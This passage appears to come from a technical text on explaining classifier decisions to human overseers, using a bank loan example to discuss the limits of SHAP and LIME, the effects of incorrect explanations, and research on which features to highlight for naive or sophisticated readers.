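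LIME has a similar limitation. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, which the officer finds absurd. If the officer is right and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere near this case. Most models are wrong somewhere, though, so this is weak evidence about this decision. The officer's intuition may also be wrong. A higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but Freiesleben and colleagues point out that exceptionally high incomes may come from unstable self-employment.

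They propose other evidence that would justify reversing a decision:

- A recorded value is false, and the model decides differently once someone corrects it.
- A fact that the model never received changes the picture, as the former bank's letter does in the loan case.
- Equally good models disagree about the applicant.

A developer can usually train many models that are about equally accurate and differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. Suppose that 70 out of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 30 approve. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. This assumes that the recorded features are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to trust its chosen model more than the others.

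Explanations can still help an overseer find such evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error may be a starting point for a challenge. But *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) finds that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. It outlines a modified version that would suit challenges better.

### The same influence from different classifiers

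An officer may also misjudge how the classifier would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its influences add up to the whole difference from the baseline, which is the efficiency condition for Shapley values. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the influence it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

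If a classifier uses only one feature, completeness alone determines that feature's influence, which is the applicant's score minus the average baseline score. The table compares three hypothetical classifiers that use only the share of income going to debts. The applicant's share is 35%, and the baseline consists of past applicants, half with a share of 15% and half with 55%.

| Score at a debt share of | 15% | 30% | 35% (applicant) | 40% | 55% | Influence |
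|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near the applicant | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 | +0.10 |
| Falling near the applicant | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.37 | +0.10 |
| Rising near the applicant | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0 |

An officer who sees +0.10 will probably assume that paying off some debt would lower the applicant's score. But a small repayment changes nothing with the flat classifier and raises the score with the falling one. The rising classifier is the only one where a small repayment lowers the score, and its influence is zero. All three influences correctly compare the applicant with the baseline, but they don't describe how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's debt.

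Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any complete and linear method. For any behaviour near the case and any number, some classifier has that behaviour and receives that number as its influence score. So no rule for reading the score can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise rising classifiers at least 90% of the time, the guarantee for falling ones can be no higher than 10%. Someone who ignored the score and answered "rising" at random nine times out of ten would do equally well.

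The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood the officer is asking about, as it does here. The second is that the classifier comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most methods give the right answer for linear models. The proof covers only features that are continuous or have many possible values, so it does not apply to a yes-or-no feature such as "missed payments".

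How worrying this is depends on whether real classifiers behave like the ones in the proof. A bank could, for example, train a classifier whose score never falls as debt rises, which would rule out the second row of the table. The theorem concerns the worst case in a family of classifiers and doesn't show how often influence scores mislead for a typical one.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. For a very simple family of formulas with one random coefficient, the influence had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the influences to predict whether slightly raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Simpler methods, including plain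 gradients and LIME, could do better on simple tables, but every method was comparable to guessing on images.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave. SHAP is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if the reader also knows that the tree's depth is limited. Counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but informative for functions without steep slopes or sharp bends. A bank can therefore make the same scores more informative to its officers by keeping its classifier simple and telling them so.

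An overseer can also answer questions about small changes more directly by running the model repeatedly with different inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. If the officer's screen has a field for trying other values, the officer can enter debt shares of 30% and 40% and see which row of the table applies. This takes more work when several features change together, because the number of combinations grows quickly.

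### What people do with incorrect explanations

Sometimes an explanation points to the wrong part of the input. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much this affects people's understanding. They showed 200 participants jagged curves, each containing a peak or a valley that determined whether a simulated AI labelled it Class A or Class B. The curves had many similar bumps, so participants needed a coloured overlay to find the one that determined the label. Depending on the group, the overlay covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region, and the rest of the overlay fell on an irrelevant stretch next to it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's label for 20 new curves.

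| Correctness of the overlay | Labels predicted correctly | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The groups whose overlays were 70% and 55% correct did clearly worse than the group whose overlays were fully correct. Nobody in either group predicted more than 75% of the labels correctly, and guessing would give 50%. The difference between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the 70% group already understood little.

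Even fully correct overlays helped only some participants, and many of the others stayed near chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the overlays were fully correct, so an overseer's feeling of having understood is least reliable when the explanation is flawed. Participants did not accept or override advice, so the experiment shows an effect on understanding but does not test whether decisions change.

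Morrison and colleagues asked 136 participants to identify birds with the help of an AI, and sometimes paired correct advice with an incorrect explanation that did not fit the picture. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, especially non-experts. Part of the harm was that participants missed chances to accept correct advice. The study cannot show whether they misunderstood the AI or just stopped trusting it. Bad explanations are also relatively easy to catch in bird identification, because anyone can compare a description of the wing with the wing itself, whereas a loan officer has no similar way to see that an influence score of +0.10 is wrong.

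*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found a similar effect when people inspected images of chocolate for faults. Sometimes the AI correctly reported a fault but highlighted an intact area. Some participants apparently looked there, found nothing and concluded that the chocolate was fine, so for these images a misplaced highlight could be worse than no highlight.

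Incorrect explanations may also have lasting effects. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles. Incorrect explanations lowered participants' performance with the AI and impaired their ability to do the task alone afterwards.

### Reading a large influence on an odd feature

Suppose the loan officer opens a file with a score of 0.31, and the largest influence, +0.12, comes from the hour the applicant submitted the form, 3 a.m. If the display uses exact marginal Shapley values, the officer can infer that the classifier uses the hour in some way. Conditional Shapley values do not support even that inference, because they can be nonzero for a feature the classifier ignores. In either case, it makes sense to check whether the recorded hour is right, since the applicant may have applied from another time zone.

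The officer cannot conclude that people who apply at night repay less often. The hour could be a suppressor, or the classifier could have picked up an accident of the training data. To check, the bank's analysts can compare default rates by hour and retrain the classifier without the feature. If default rates are the same at all hours but accuracy on new cases drops without the feature, the hour is probably helping the classifier interpret something else. If accuracy does not change, the bank can drop the feature. An odd feature may also be a real predictor that people have overlooked.

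The officer also cannot subtract 0.12 from the score to learn what it would have been if the applicant had applied at noon. If entering noon gives a score of 0.24, the classifier still recommends refusal, so the application time did not decide the case.

A bank cannot expect its officers to work all this out from a bar chart. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) argues that explanations often do not mean what people expect, and that interpreting them correctly takes expert knowledge. The bank could name the comparison group and print a warning that the score does not predict the effect of changing the feature. The officer should decide this application on the applicant's documents and report the 3 a.m. finding to the developers, because the same problem may affect thousands of other files.

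## Which features should be shown when the overseer can read only a few?

The bank's classifier uses twelve features, but a loan officer with a few minutes per file may only have time to read three. The bank therefore has to choose at most *k* of the *d* features so that the decision the officer makes from them has the lowest expected loss. Loss measures how bad a decision is, for example by how many euros it costs.

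Most displays show the *k* features with the largest influence scores. This rule does not account for what a person will infer about the features left out.

### Why the largest influence may be a poor choice

Suppose the average score is 0.24 and an applicant's score of 0.31 is the sum of that average and the influences of three features. The officer knows how each feature affects the score but sees only one feature and not the score, and assumes average values for the other two.

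| Only feature shown | Influence | Score the officer expects | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.12 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Long-standing customer | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Share of income going to debts | +0.05 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Showing only the debt share, the feature with the smallest influence, gives the best estimate because the other two features nearly cancel out. But an officer who sees only the debt share doesn't learn about the missed payments, so would never look for the former bank's letter. Which feature to show depends on what the officer has to get right, so the designer must define the loss before choosing a selection rule.

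One-sided selection causes a larger error. If the screen lists only the features that support refusal, the officer adds 0.12 and 0.05 to the average and expects a score of 0.41. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations built from the predicted class can make the prediction look more likely than it is, because they may omit features that count against it.

### Fixed and case-by-case selection

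In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) analyse the selection problem mathematically. In their model, a program has access to all the features of a case *x*. A highlighting policy σ selects a set σ(x) of at most *k* features for each case, and the reader sees their true values. The reader then forms a belief about the hidden features and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The program's designer and the reader have the same goal.

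The program gives no score or recommendation. Guo and Spiess argue that highlighting gives readers context they can combine with their own knowledge. The displayed values are also real entries from the file, whereas a language model's summary might contain false ones. A designer with other goals could still mislead the reader by leaving out the most relevant features.

A small example shows why it can help to choose different features for different cases. Suppose an applicant's file contains three independent yes-or-no features, and the program may show the reader only one. The reader estimates each hidden feature as the share of all applicants who have it. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the reader's estimates and the true values. This applicant has a partner on the application, no confirmation of income from the employer and no past bankruptcy, written as (1, 0, 0).

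| Feature | Share of applicants | This applicant | Loss if hidden | Total loss if only this feature is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint application | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 2. Income confirmed by employer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 3. Past bankruptcy | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.06 |

A fixed display shows the same feature for every applicant, so the designer must choose the feature with the highest average loss when hidden. For a feature with share *p*, that average is p(1 − p), which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.09 for the three features. The joint application has the highest average, so it is the best fixed choice, but showing it leaves a loss of 0.82 for this applicant's file. A program that chooses case by case shows the missing confirmation of income, the surprising feature in this file, and leaves a loss of 0.26.

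Case-by-case selection also has a lower average loss, about 0.074 compared with 0.18 for the best fixed display. In 81% of files, features 2 and 3 both have their usual values, so the program shows feature 1, leaving a loss of 0.02. In 18%, one of them is unusual and the program shows it, leaving a loss of 0.26. In the remaining 1%, both are unusual and the loss is 1.06. A feature that is almost always the same is the best one to show in the rare file where it differs, even though it is a poor choice for a fixed display.

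Selecting features case by case still works better than showing a fixed set when files are long. Guo and Spiess derive formulas for a large number of independent yes-or-no features. If each feature is unusual in 20% of cases and the program can show a tenth of the features, the loss per feature is 0.144 with a fixed set and 0.096 with case-by-case selection.

### Naive and sophisticated readers

An officer who knows the selection rule can learn from what is missing. If the screen shows the joint application, the officer can conclude that the income is confirmed and that there is no past bankruptcy, because the program would otherwise have shown one of those. Guo and Spiess call a reader who makes such inferences sophisticated. A naive reader takes the displayed values at face value and ignores why the program chose them. If I is the displayed set and X_I its values, their beliefs about a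 case X are

naive: P(X | X_I)

sophisticated: P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I).

In the three-feature example, the average loss falls from 0.074 for a naive officer to 0.057 for a sophisticated one if the program shows feature 2 when features 2 and 3 are both unusual.

A policy designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones. In Guo and Spiess's first example, one feature is 0 or 1 and the other is 0 or *B*, where *B* is an odd number. All four combinations are equally likely, and the program may show one feature. It shows the first if the two values add up to an odd number and the second otherwise. With B = 9, this gives:

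| True case | Program shows | Sophisticated reader concludes | Naive reader's guess for the hidden feature | Naive reader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Second = 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | First = 1 | (1, 0) | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| (0, 9) | First = 0 | (0, 9) | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| (1, 9) | Second = 9 | (1, 9) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The sophisticated reader always recovers the whole case. The naive reader's average loss is 10.25, but it would be only 0.25 if the program always showed the second feature. The gap is (B² − 1)/8, which grows without limit as *B* increases. Guo and Spiess call this gap the price of complexity.

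Designing for naive readers also has a drawback, which the paper calls the price of simplicity. Suppose each of the two features is either 0 or 9. A program can show the first feature when the two are equal and the second when they differ, and a sophisticated reader can again work out both values. For a naive reader, the lowest average loss a program can achieve by showing one feature is 20.25. If the program always shows the same feature, a sophisticated reader does no better.

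When a designer does not know how people will read the display, designing for naive readers is safer. Under any policy, a sophisticated reader with correct beliefs about the population does at least as well on average as a naive one, so the policy that is best for naive readers also has the best worst case.

### Do people notice what is missing?

Experiments in economics suggest that many people take selected information at face value, without accounting for how it was selected. In Enke (2020), *What You See Is All There Is*, a computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the guessed side of 100, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this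 rule.

Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 150 and 110. The visible numbers average 125. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate of the average of all six is (500 + 140)/6, or about 107. A substantial share of participants averaged only the numbers they saw. Among those whose answers were stable, 87% made either the full correction or none.

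Many participants apparently never thought about the missing numbers. An on-screen reminder to consider them reduced the neglect by about half. Participants neglected missing numbers more when the number sets were more complicated, even though working out a missing number was no harder. A loan officer with a complicated file may therefore be especially likely to overlook features the display omits, and a line such as "nine other features not shown" could help.

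Feedback may also affect how readers interpret missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence that people also neglected missing information in an investment game where they could learn from others' outcomes. These experiments did not use displays of a classifier's features, but they give designers little reason to assume that readers will account for what they aren't shown.

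### Selection without hidden messages

Researchers have found a similar problem in machine learning, where developers often train a selector, which picks a few features, together with a predictor, which sees only those features. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, describe earlier work in which such a pair recognised handwritten digits from a single pixel per image. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, so anyone who took the pixel for an explanation would have been misled.

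Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that the choice of which features to show reveals nothing about the hidden features or the answer, beyond what the shown values reveal, only if the probability of that choice depends solely on those values. Readers who consider why those features were chosen then draw the same conclusions as readers who don't.

Their method meets this condition by revealing features one step at a time. The program starts with no information about the case. It uses only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop or what to reveal next, and it never hides a feature it has revealed. For example, a loan display might always show the debt share first, then income if that share is high or payment history if it is low.

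The drawback is that the program cannot pick a feature because its value is surprising, since it can use a value only after revealing it. In the three-feature example, a program that may show only one feature can do no better under this condition than the fixed display, whose average loss is 0.18. A bank has to weigh that loss against the benefit of a display that officers cannot misread by ignoring the selection rule.

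### Finding the best set

Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even if all features are yes-or-no and the program may show only one. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

In the proof, each possible display is a message. With *d* yes-or-no features and room to show one, the display can be empty or show one feature with a value of 0 or 1, which gives 2*d* + 1 messages. A sophisticated reader interprets a message as the group of cases that would have produced it, so the designer must sort cases into groups whose members call for similar decisions. Guo and Spiess construct cases where this sorting is equivalent to dividing points into two tight clusters, a problem known to be NP-hard.

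Naive readers make the task easier because their conclusions about one case do not depend on what the program shows for others. For each case, the program can try every set of up to *k* features, calculate what the reader would do and keep the set with the lowest loss. With twelve features and a limit of three, there are only 299 sets to try. For any fixed *k*, the number of sets grows polynomially with *d*, but trying them all can still be impractical, since there are about 1.9 billion ways to choose ten features out of 43.

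Guo and Spiess therefore compare three faster rules:

- The deviation rule shows the *k* features whose values are furthest from their averages.
- The marginal rule calculates how much the loss would fall if each feature were the only one shown, and takes the *k* best.
- The greedy rule adds the feature that reduces the loss most, recalculates the reader's beliefs, and repeats. It stops early if no single addition would help.

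All three make the best choice for a naive reader when the features are independent and yes-or-no and the loss is the squared loss used above. In the file (1, 0, 0), they all select the missing confirmation of income. The deviation rule is also close to the best choice when the features are only weakly related, meaning that seeing a few of them barely changes what the reader expects of the others.

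Strong relationships between features cause two problems. The first is redundancy. An applicant's salary and total income may each be very informative, but showing both adds little to showing one. The marginal rule can choose both because it doesn't recalculate how much each remaining feature would add after choosing one. The greedy rule does, so it usually chooses a different second feature.

A true fact can also make a naive reader's picture of an applicant less accurate. Suppose an earlier check has removed everyone with both missed payments and a low income. Of the remaining applicants, a third have neither problem, a third have only missed payments and a third have only a low income. For an applicant with neither, an officer who sees no features assumes a one-third chance of each, a loss of 2/9 or about 0.22. If the screen shows "no missed payments", the officer thinks a low income is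 50% likely, and the loss rises to 0.25.

The greedy rule shows no features in this case, which is the best choice if there is room for only one. If there is room for two, the deviation rule shows both and reduces the loss to zero, but the greedy rule still shows none because neither feature helps on its own.

### A simulation with 1,521 homes

Guo and Spiess tested the rules on survey data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Each home had 44 recorded characteristics, including the owner's estimate of its market value, which the program could never show. They simulated a naive reader who knew the average of every characteristic and how the characteristics varied together, and who used the displayed ones to estimate the rest. Half of the loss came from errors about the market value and half from errors about the other characteristics. They scaled the loss so that an empty display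 scored 1.

| Characteristics shown | Same set for every home | Deviation rule | Marginal rule | Greedy rule without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

With ten characteristics, the greedy rule reduced the loss by 58% compared with the fixed set, and its loss was also lower than when all 43 were shown. With early stopping and no other limit, it showed a median of 25 characteristics and reached a loss of 0.13. Trying every set of three gave a loss of 0.23, only slightly better than the greedy rule's 0.25.

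The deviation rule chose features case by case but did worse than the fixed set at every size short of showing everything. It picks unusual values regardless of what they let the reader infer about the rest of the home, so a display that highlights only what is unusual about a file could be worse than a well-chosen standard list.

The greedy rule's results also depend on knowing the right answer in advance. To choose which of a home's characteristics to show, the program calculated the reader's error using the home's recorded market value, so it could pick whichever ones happened to lead the reader towards that value. This is how ten characteristics could beat all 43. A bank cannot do the same, because it does not know whether an applicant will repay.

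Under the simulation's own statistical model, an average error of about 0.24 remains even when the reader sees everything except the market values. No selection rule without access to those values could be expected to do better, so ten characteristics chosen this way could improve on the fixed set by at most about 39%. A bank could use the classifier's full prediction as the target instead of the unknown outcome. Showing every feature would then leave no loss for a reader who knew how to use them all, so a short list could at best match the full one, and the reason to use it would be the officer's limited time.

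Guo and Spiess also simulated sophisticated readers. On artificial homes generated from the statistical model, sophisticated readers did better than naive ones whenever the program chose by the marginal or greedy rule. On the real homes, they did slightly worse, with a loss of 0.44 compared with 0.39 for naive readers when the greedy rule showed one characteristic. Guo and Spiess attribute this mainly to differences between the real homes and the model. A reader who draws conclusions from the program's choices needs an accurate idea of which cases would have led to those choices.

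An officer may know things the program does not, such as the contents of the former bank's letter. Guo and Spiess prove that such knowledge can only reduce a sophisticated reader's expected loss, so if a policy is designed for a reader who knows nothing else, the expected loss for that reader is a guaranteed worst case. The proof does not extend to naive readers. A designer could also try to select complementary information, which Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) measure in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*.

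### Readers who misjudge a feature

The simulated readers knew how the features were related. Real overseers may give a feature too much or too little weight, and may correct this with experience. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies how a program should choose features for such a person. In its main example, a program decides which tests a doctor should run to estimate a patient's risk of infection, and the doctor interprets the results.

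The true risk is a weighted sum of independent test results, all measured on a common scale. Test *i* has the true weight aᵢ, but the doctor gives it the weight hᵢ and assumes an average result for any test that was not run. A test left out adds aᵢ² to the expected squared error, while a test the doctor uses adds (aᵢ − hᵢ)². The value of choosing a test is therefore

aᵢ² − (aᵢ − hᵢ)².

The first term is the test's informativeness, and the second is the divergence between the doctor's weight and the true weight. When the true weight is positive, the test helps only if the doctor's weight is between zero and twice the true weight.

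| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Informativeness | Divergence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

Without any tests, the expected squared error is 0.14. Running tests 2 and 3 reduces it to 0.0925, the best result for a single patient. Running all three raises it to 0.2525, because the doctor relies far too heavily on test 1. Noti and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, many weather apps show humidity, which people generally know how to interpret, although the dew point better measures how uncomfortable humid air feels.

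Leaving out test 1 increases the total error in the long run, because the doctor never learns to use it. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. With only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. The total without test 1 is therefore lower after two patients, at 0.1825 compared with 0.2525, but higher after three, at 0.2725.

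Noti and colleagues describe this trade-off with a patience parameter δ between 0 and 1. An error *t* patients from now counts δᵗ times as much as an error on the current patient. The same formula applies if the doctor and program stop working together with probability 1 − δ after each patient. They would then see 1/(1 − δ) patients on average.

If each use of a test leaves a fraction *w* of the doctor's misjudgment of its weight, the value of always including the test is

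aᵢ²/(1 − δ) − (aᵢ − hᵢ)²/(1 − δw²).

For test 1, this becomes positive at δ = 0.64, or about three patients, if one use is enough to learn the weight (w = 0). The threshold rises to 0.70, or just over three patients, if each use halves the misjudgment, and to 0.90, or about ten patients, if each use removes only a tenth of it.

Noti and colleagues prove that, in this model, always choosing the same set of features is at least as good as any changing sequence, including one that starts with easy features and introduces harder ones later. If a difficult feature is worth teaching at all, delaying it only postpones the benefit. With more patience or faster learning, the program selects more informative features, and with enough patience it selects the *k* most informative ones.

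The program needs estimates of the true weights, the doctor's weights and the speed of learning, and any of these could be wrong. Noti and colleagues show that these errors do limited harm. A small error changes which of two features the program selects only when their values are close, and then the wrong choice makes little difference.

This result is compatible with the advantage of case-by-case selection, because Noti and colleagues' program chooses tests before anyone knows the results, whereas Guo and Spiess's program can search the whole file for surprises. But case-by-case selection may slow down learning, because an officer who rarely sees a feature gets little practice judging it. A bank could show the same two features on every screen and reserve a third place for whatever matters most in that file.

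Withholding an informative feature because the reader would misuse it also raises an ethical question. Noti and colleagues note that no formal line separates simplifying a problem for someone from manipulating them. They find it more troubling when a program leads a doctor to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives. In their model, the program cannot show the doctor how much weight a test deserves. A loan display can at least show how much weight the classifier gave each feature, which may correct an officer's misjudgment without hiding the feature.

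The model also assumes that the doctor's weights approach the true ones with use, without specifying what feedback causes this. Loan officers get little such feedback, so they may learn very slowly from ordinary work, which favours showing features they already understand. The bank could speed up their learning by having them practise on old files with known outcomes, and then add harder features to the display.

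## Should the display show what the overseer expects or what the overseer lacks?

A loan officer already knows that missed payments matter but may never have noticed that a recent job change matters too. If the screen has room for only one of these features, the bank could show missed payments, which the officer considers relevant, because the officer can quickly judge whether the classifier has used them sensibly. Or it could show the job change as complementary information, because the officer gains little from seeing again what they have already taken into account. Guo and Spiess's comparison of highlighting rules doesn't establish which choice is better, because their simulated readers already know how the features relate to one another.

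### Keeping the features people consider relevant

People who explain something usually give only the causes that will be useful to the listener. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. LIME picked the ten most influential words in each review, and the screen highlighted them in blue if they pointed to a positive review and in red if negative. The selective version greyed out any that participants would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "to".

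The researchers predicted those words by asking people about ten sample reviews and training a small model to generalise from the answers to other words. The first study had 118 participants. One group wrote down the words they found important, and another marked whether they agreed with the words LIME had highlighted. Each person in these two groups saw a display based on their own answers, while a control group skipped the questions and saw the ordinary highlights. Everyone then judged the same 20 reviews with the AI's help, and the AI was wrong about half of them.

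Participants with selective explanations felt they understood the AI better and found it more useful. They also found the study more mentally demanding, probably because of the extra work at the start. Neither accuracy nor overreliance changed significantly. Participants who wrote their own lists named only about 11 words each, mostly positive ones, while those who marked LIME's words approved about 52. As a result, the model trained on the short lists often greyed out useful words such as "best" and "like".

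The second study, with 161 participants, used the pooled answers of the people who had marked LIME's words, so its participants didn't have to give their own. When participants saw randomly chosen reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. Half of the AI's predictions were again wrong, so these figures imply that participants caught more errors (the error recovery rate rose from 55.6% to 68.5%) without rejecting more correct predictions (the agreement rate stayed at about 94% to 95%).

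Two other groups in the second study saw the 20 reviews from the first study, and selective explanations brought no significant gain on those reviews. Lai and colleagues suspect that the 20 reviews were unrepresentative, since two of them accounted for a large share of the mistakes. The study also had no group without explanations, so although selective highlights beat ordinary ones on the random reviews, they may not beat showing no highlights.

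The greying seems to have helped by removing words that the classifier had picked up by accident. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. The method depends on people knowing which words should matter, and Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would work with answers from people who know little about the task.

A relevance filter can also hide evidence that a classifier is faulty. Most people would call "Posting" irrelevant to whether a text is about atheism, but the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined relied on that word, which revealed the fault. A loan officer's filter might likewise grey out an application time of 3 a.m. Lai and colleagues kept the greyed-out words visible partly for this reason. They also suggest highlighting features that people find abnormal when the goal is to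 find faults in a classifier.

### How people catch a wrong recommendation

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they made decisions with an AI. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone first answered 16 cases alone and later saw the same cases with the AI's predictions. The screen also showed LIME's estimates of feature influence for half of the cases, and the two most similar training cases, with the AI's predictions and the true answers, for the other half.

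The participants overrode the AI for three kinds of reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer. One participant, for example, knew that truck drivers can earn well and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others disagreed with how the AI had used a feature, such as by giving too much weight to age. Participants also overrode the AI when they saw signs that it was unreliable for this kind of case, most often because it had been wrong about both similar examples.

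The table shows how often the final answer was right, depending on who was right at first. The first figure in each cell is for income and the second for profession.

| First answer alone | AI's prediction | Final answer right with feature influences | Final answer right with similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 92%, 96% | 100%, 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 71%, 72% | 67%, 58% |
| Right | Wrong | 43%, 41% | 50%, 75% |
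| Wrong | Wrong | 4%, 9% | 29%, 21% |

A person can recognise an error from feature influences only by comparing them with a correct idea of what should matter. When both the participant and the AI were initially wrong, feature influences led to the right answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Similar examples did so in 10 of 40, because they gave participants information they had lacked, namely the true outcomes for comparable people.

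When shown feature influences, participants gave up an initially correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 18 of 31 cases. Many said they had only a weak opinion about the case, and some deferred to the AI even though the highlighted words made no sense to them.

Overall, participants were right about 60% of the time on their own, 61% to 64% with feature influences and 71% with similar examples. The AI was right 62.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues treat the numbers as exploratory because the sample was small and most participants had experience with machine learning. The recordings still show why familiar features can help an overseer who knows the subject but do little for one who has no firm view.

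### Where intuition fails

An overseer can also have a firm view that is wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers on Amazon product reviews. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative review and "problems" predicted a positive one. Customers expect parts to fit, so they mostly mention fit when a part doesn't. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". Unlike a suppressor variable, such a word is associated with the outcome on its own, but the reason is not obvious.

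The researchers showed 300 participants four unintuitive words each and asked whether each word predicted positive or negative reviews and whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the second question was always yes, because the researchers had chosen only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse. Without help, participants got the first answer right 50% of the time and both answers right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A relevance filter based on these participants' opinions would have greyed out a lot of useful evidence.

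Other groups could see a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word, a set of example reviews, or common phrases containing the word. Combining the pie chart with either the examples or the phrases worked best. Participants who saw only the pie chart gave more correct answers, but they were not significantly better at describing how a reviewer might use the word and did not find the tool helpful or trustworthy.

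Qu and colleagues warn that people shown only numbers may come to believe a classifier is right without understanding why. A pie chart for "Posting" would have looked convincing, because the word appeared almost only in posts from the atheism class. Reading a few of those posts would have been a better way to find out that the word had nothing to do with atheism.

A designer can partly predict which features will need this kind of support. Qu and colleagues had a language model estimate whether each of 600 words sounded positive or negative, and its estimates correlated with participants' judgments at 0.91. A display could use such estimates to add examples only for features likely to puzzle people, although the study covered only words in product reviews.

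### Measuring what the overseer lacks

To show complementary information, a designer first has to find it. Guo and colleagues, who applied Shapley values to complementary information, define a measure for this. Let D be the overseer's own decision and V a further piece of information. R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees whatever is in the brackets, knows how it relates to the outcome, and always makes the best decision. The agent-complementary information value of V is

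R(D and V) − R(D).

The decision D stands in for everything the overseer has used, because information that someone uses should show up in what they decide.

Suppose the bank's officers judge 100 old applications without the classifier. They refuse everyone who has missed a payment and approve everyone else. A repaid loan again earns 1,000 euros and a default costs 4,000.

| Officer's decision | Job change in the past year? | Applicants | Defaults | Result of lending to all of them |
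|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | No | 50 | 1 | +45,000 euros |
| Approve | Yes | 10 | 5 | −15,000 euros |
| Refuse | No | 30 | 12 | −30,000 euros |
| Refuse | Yes | 10 | 4 | −10,000 euros |

An ideal decision-maker who saw only the officers' decisions would follow them and earn 30,000 euros, so R(D) is 300 euros per application. Someone who also knew about the job changes would lend only to the first group and earn 45,000 euros, or 450 per application. The complementary value of the job change is therefore 150 euros per application.

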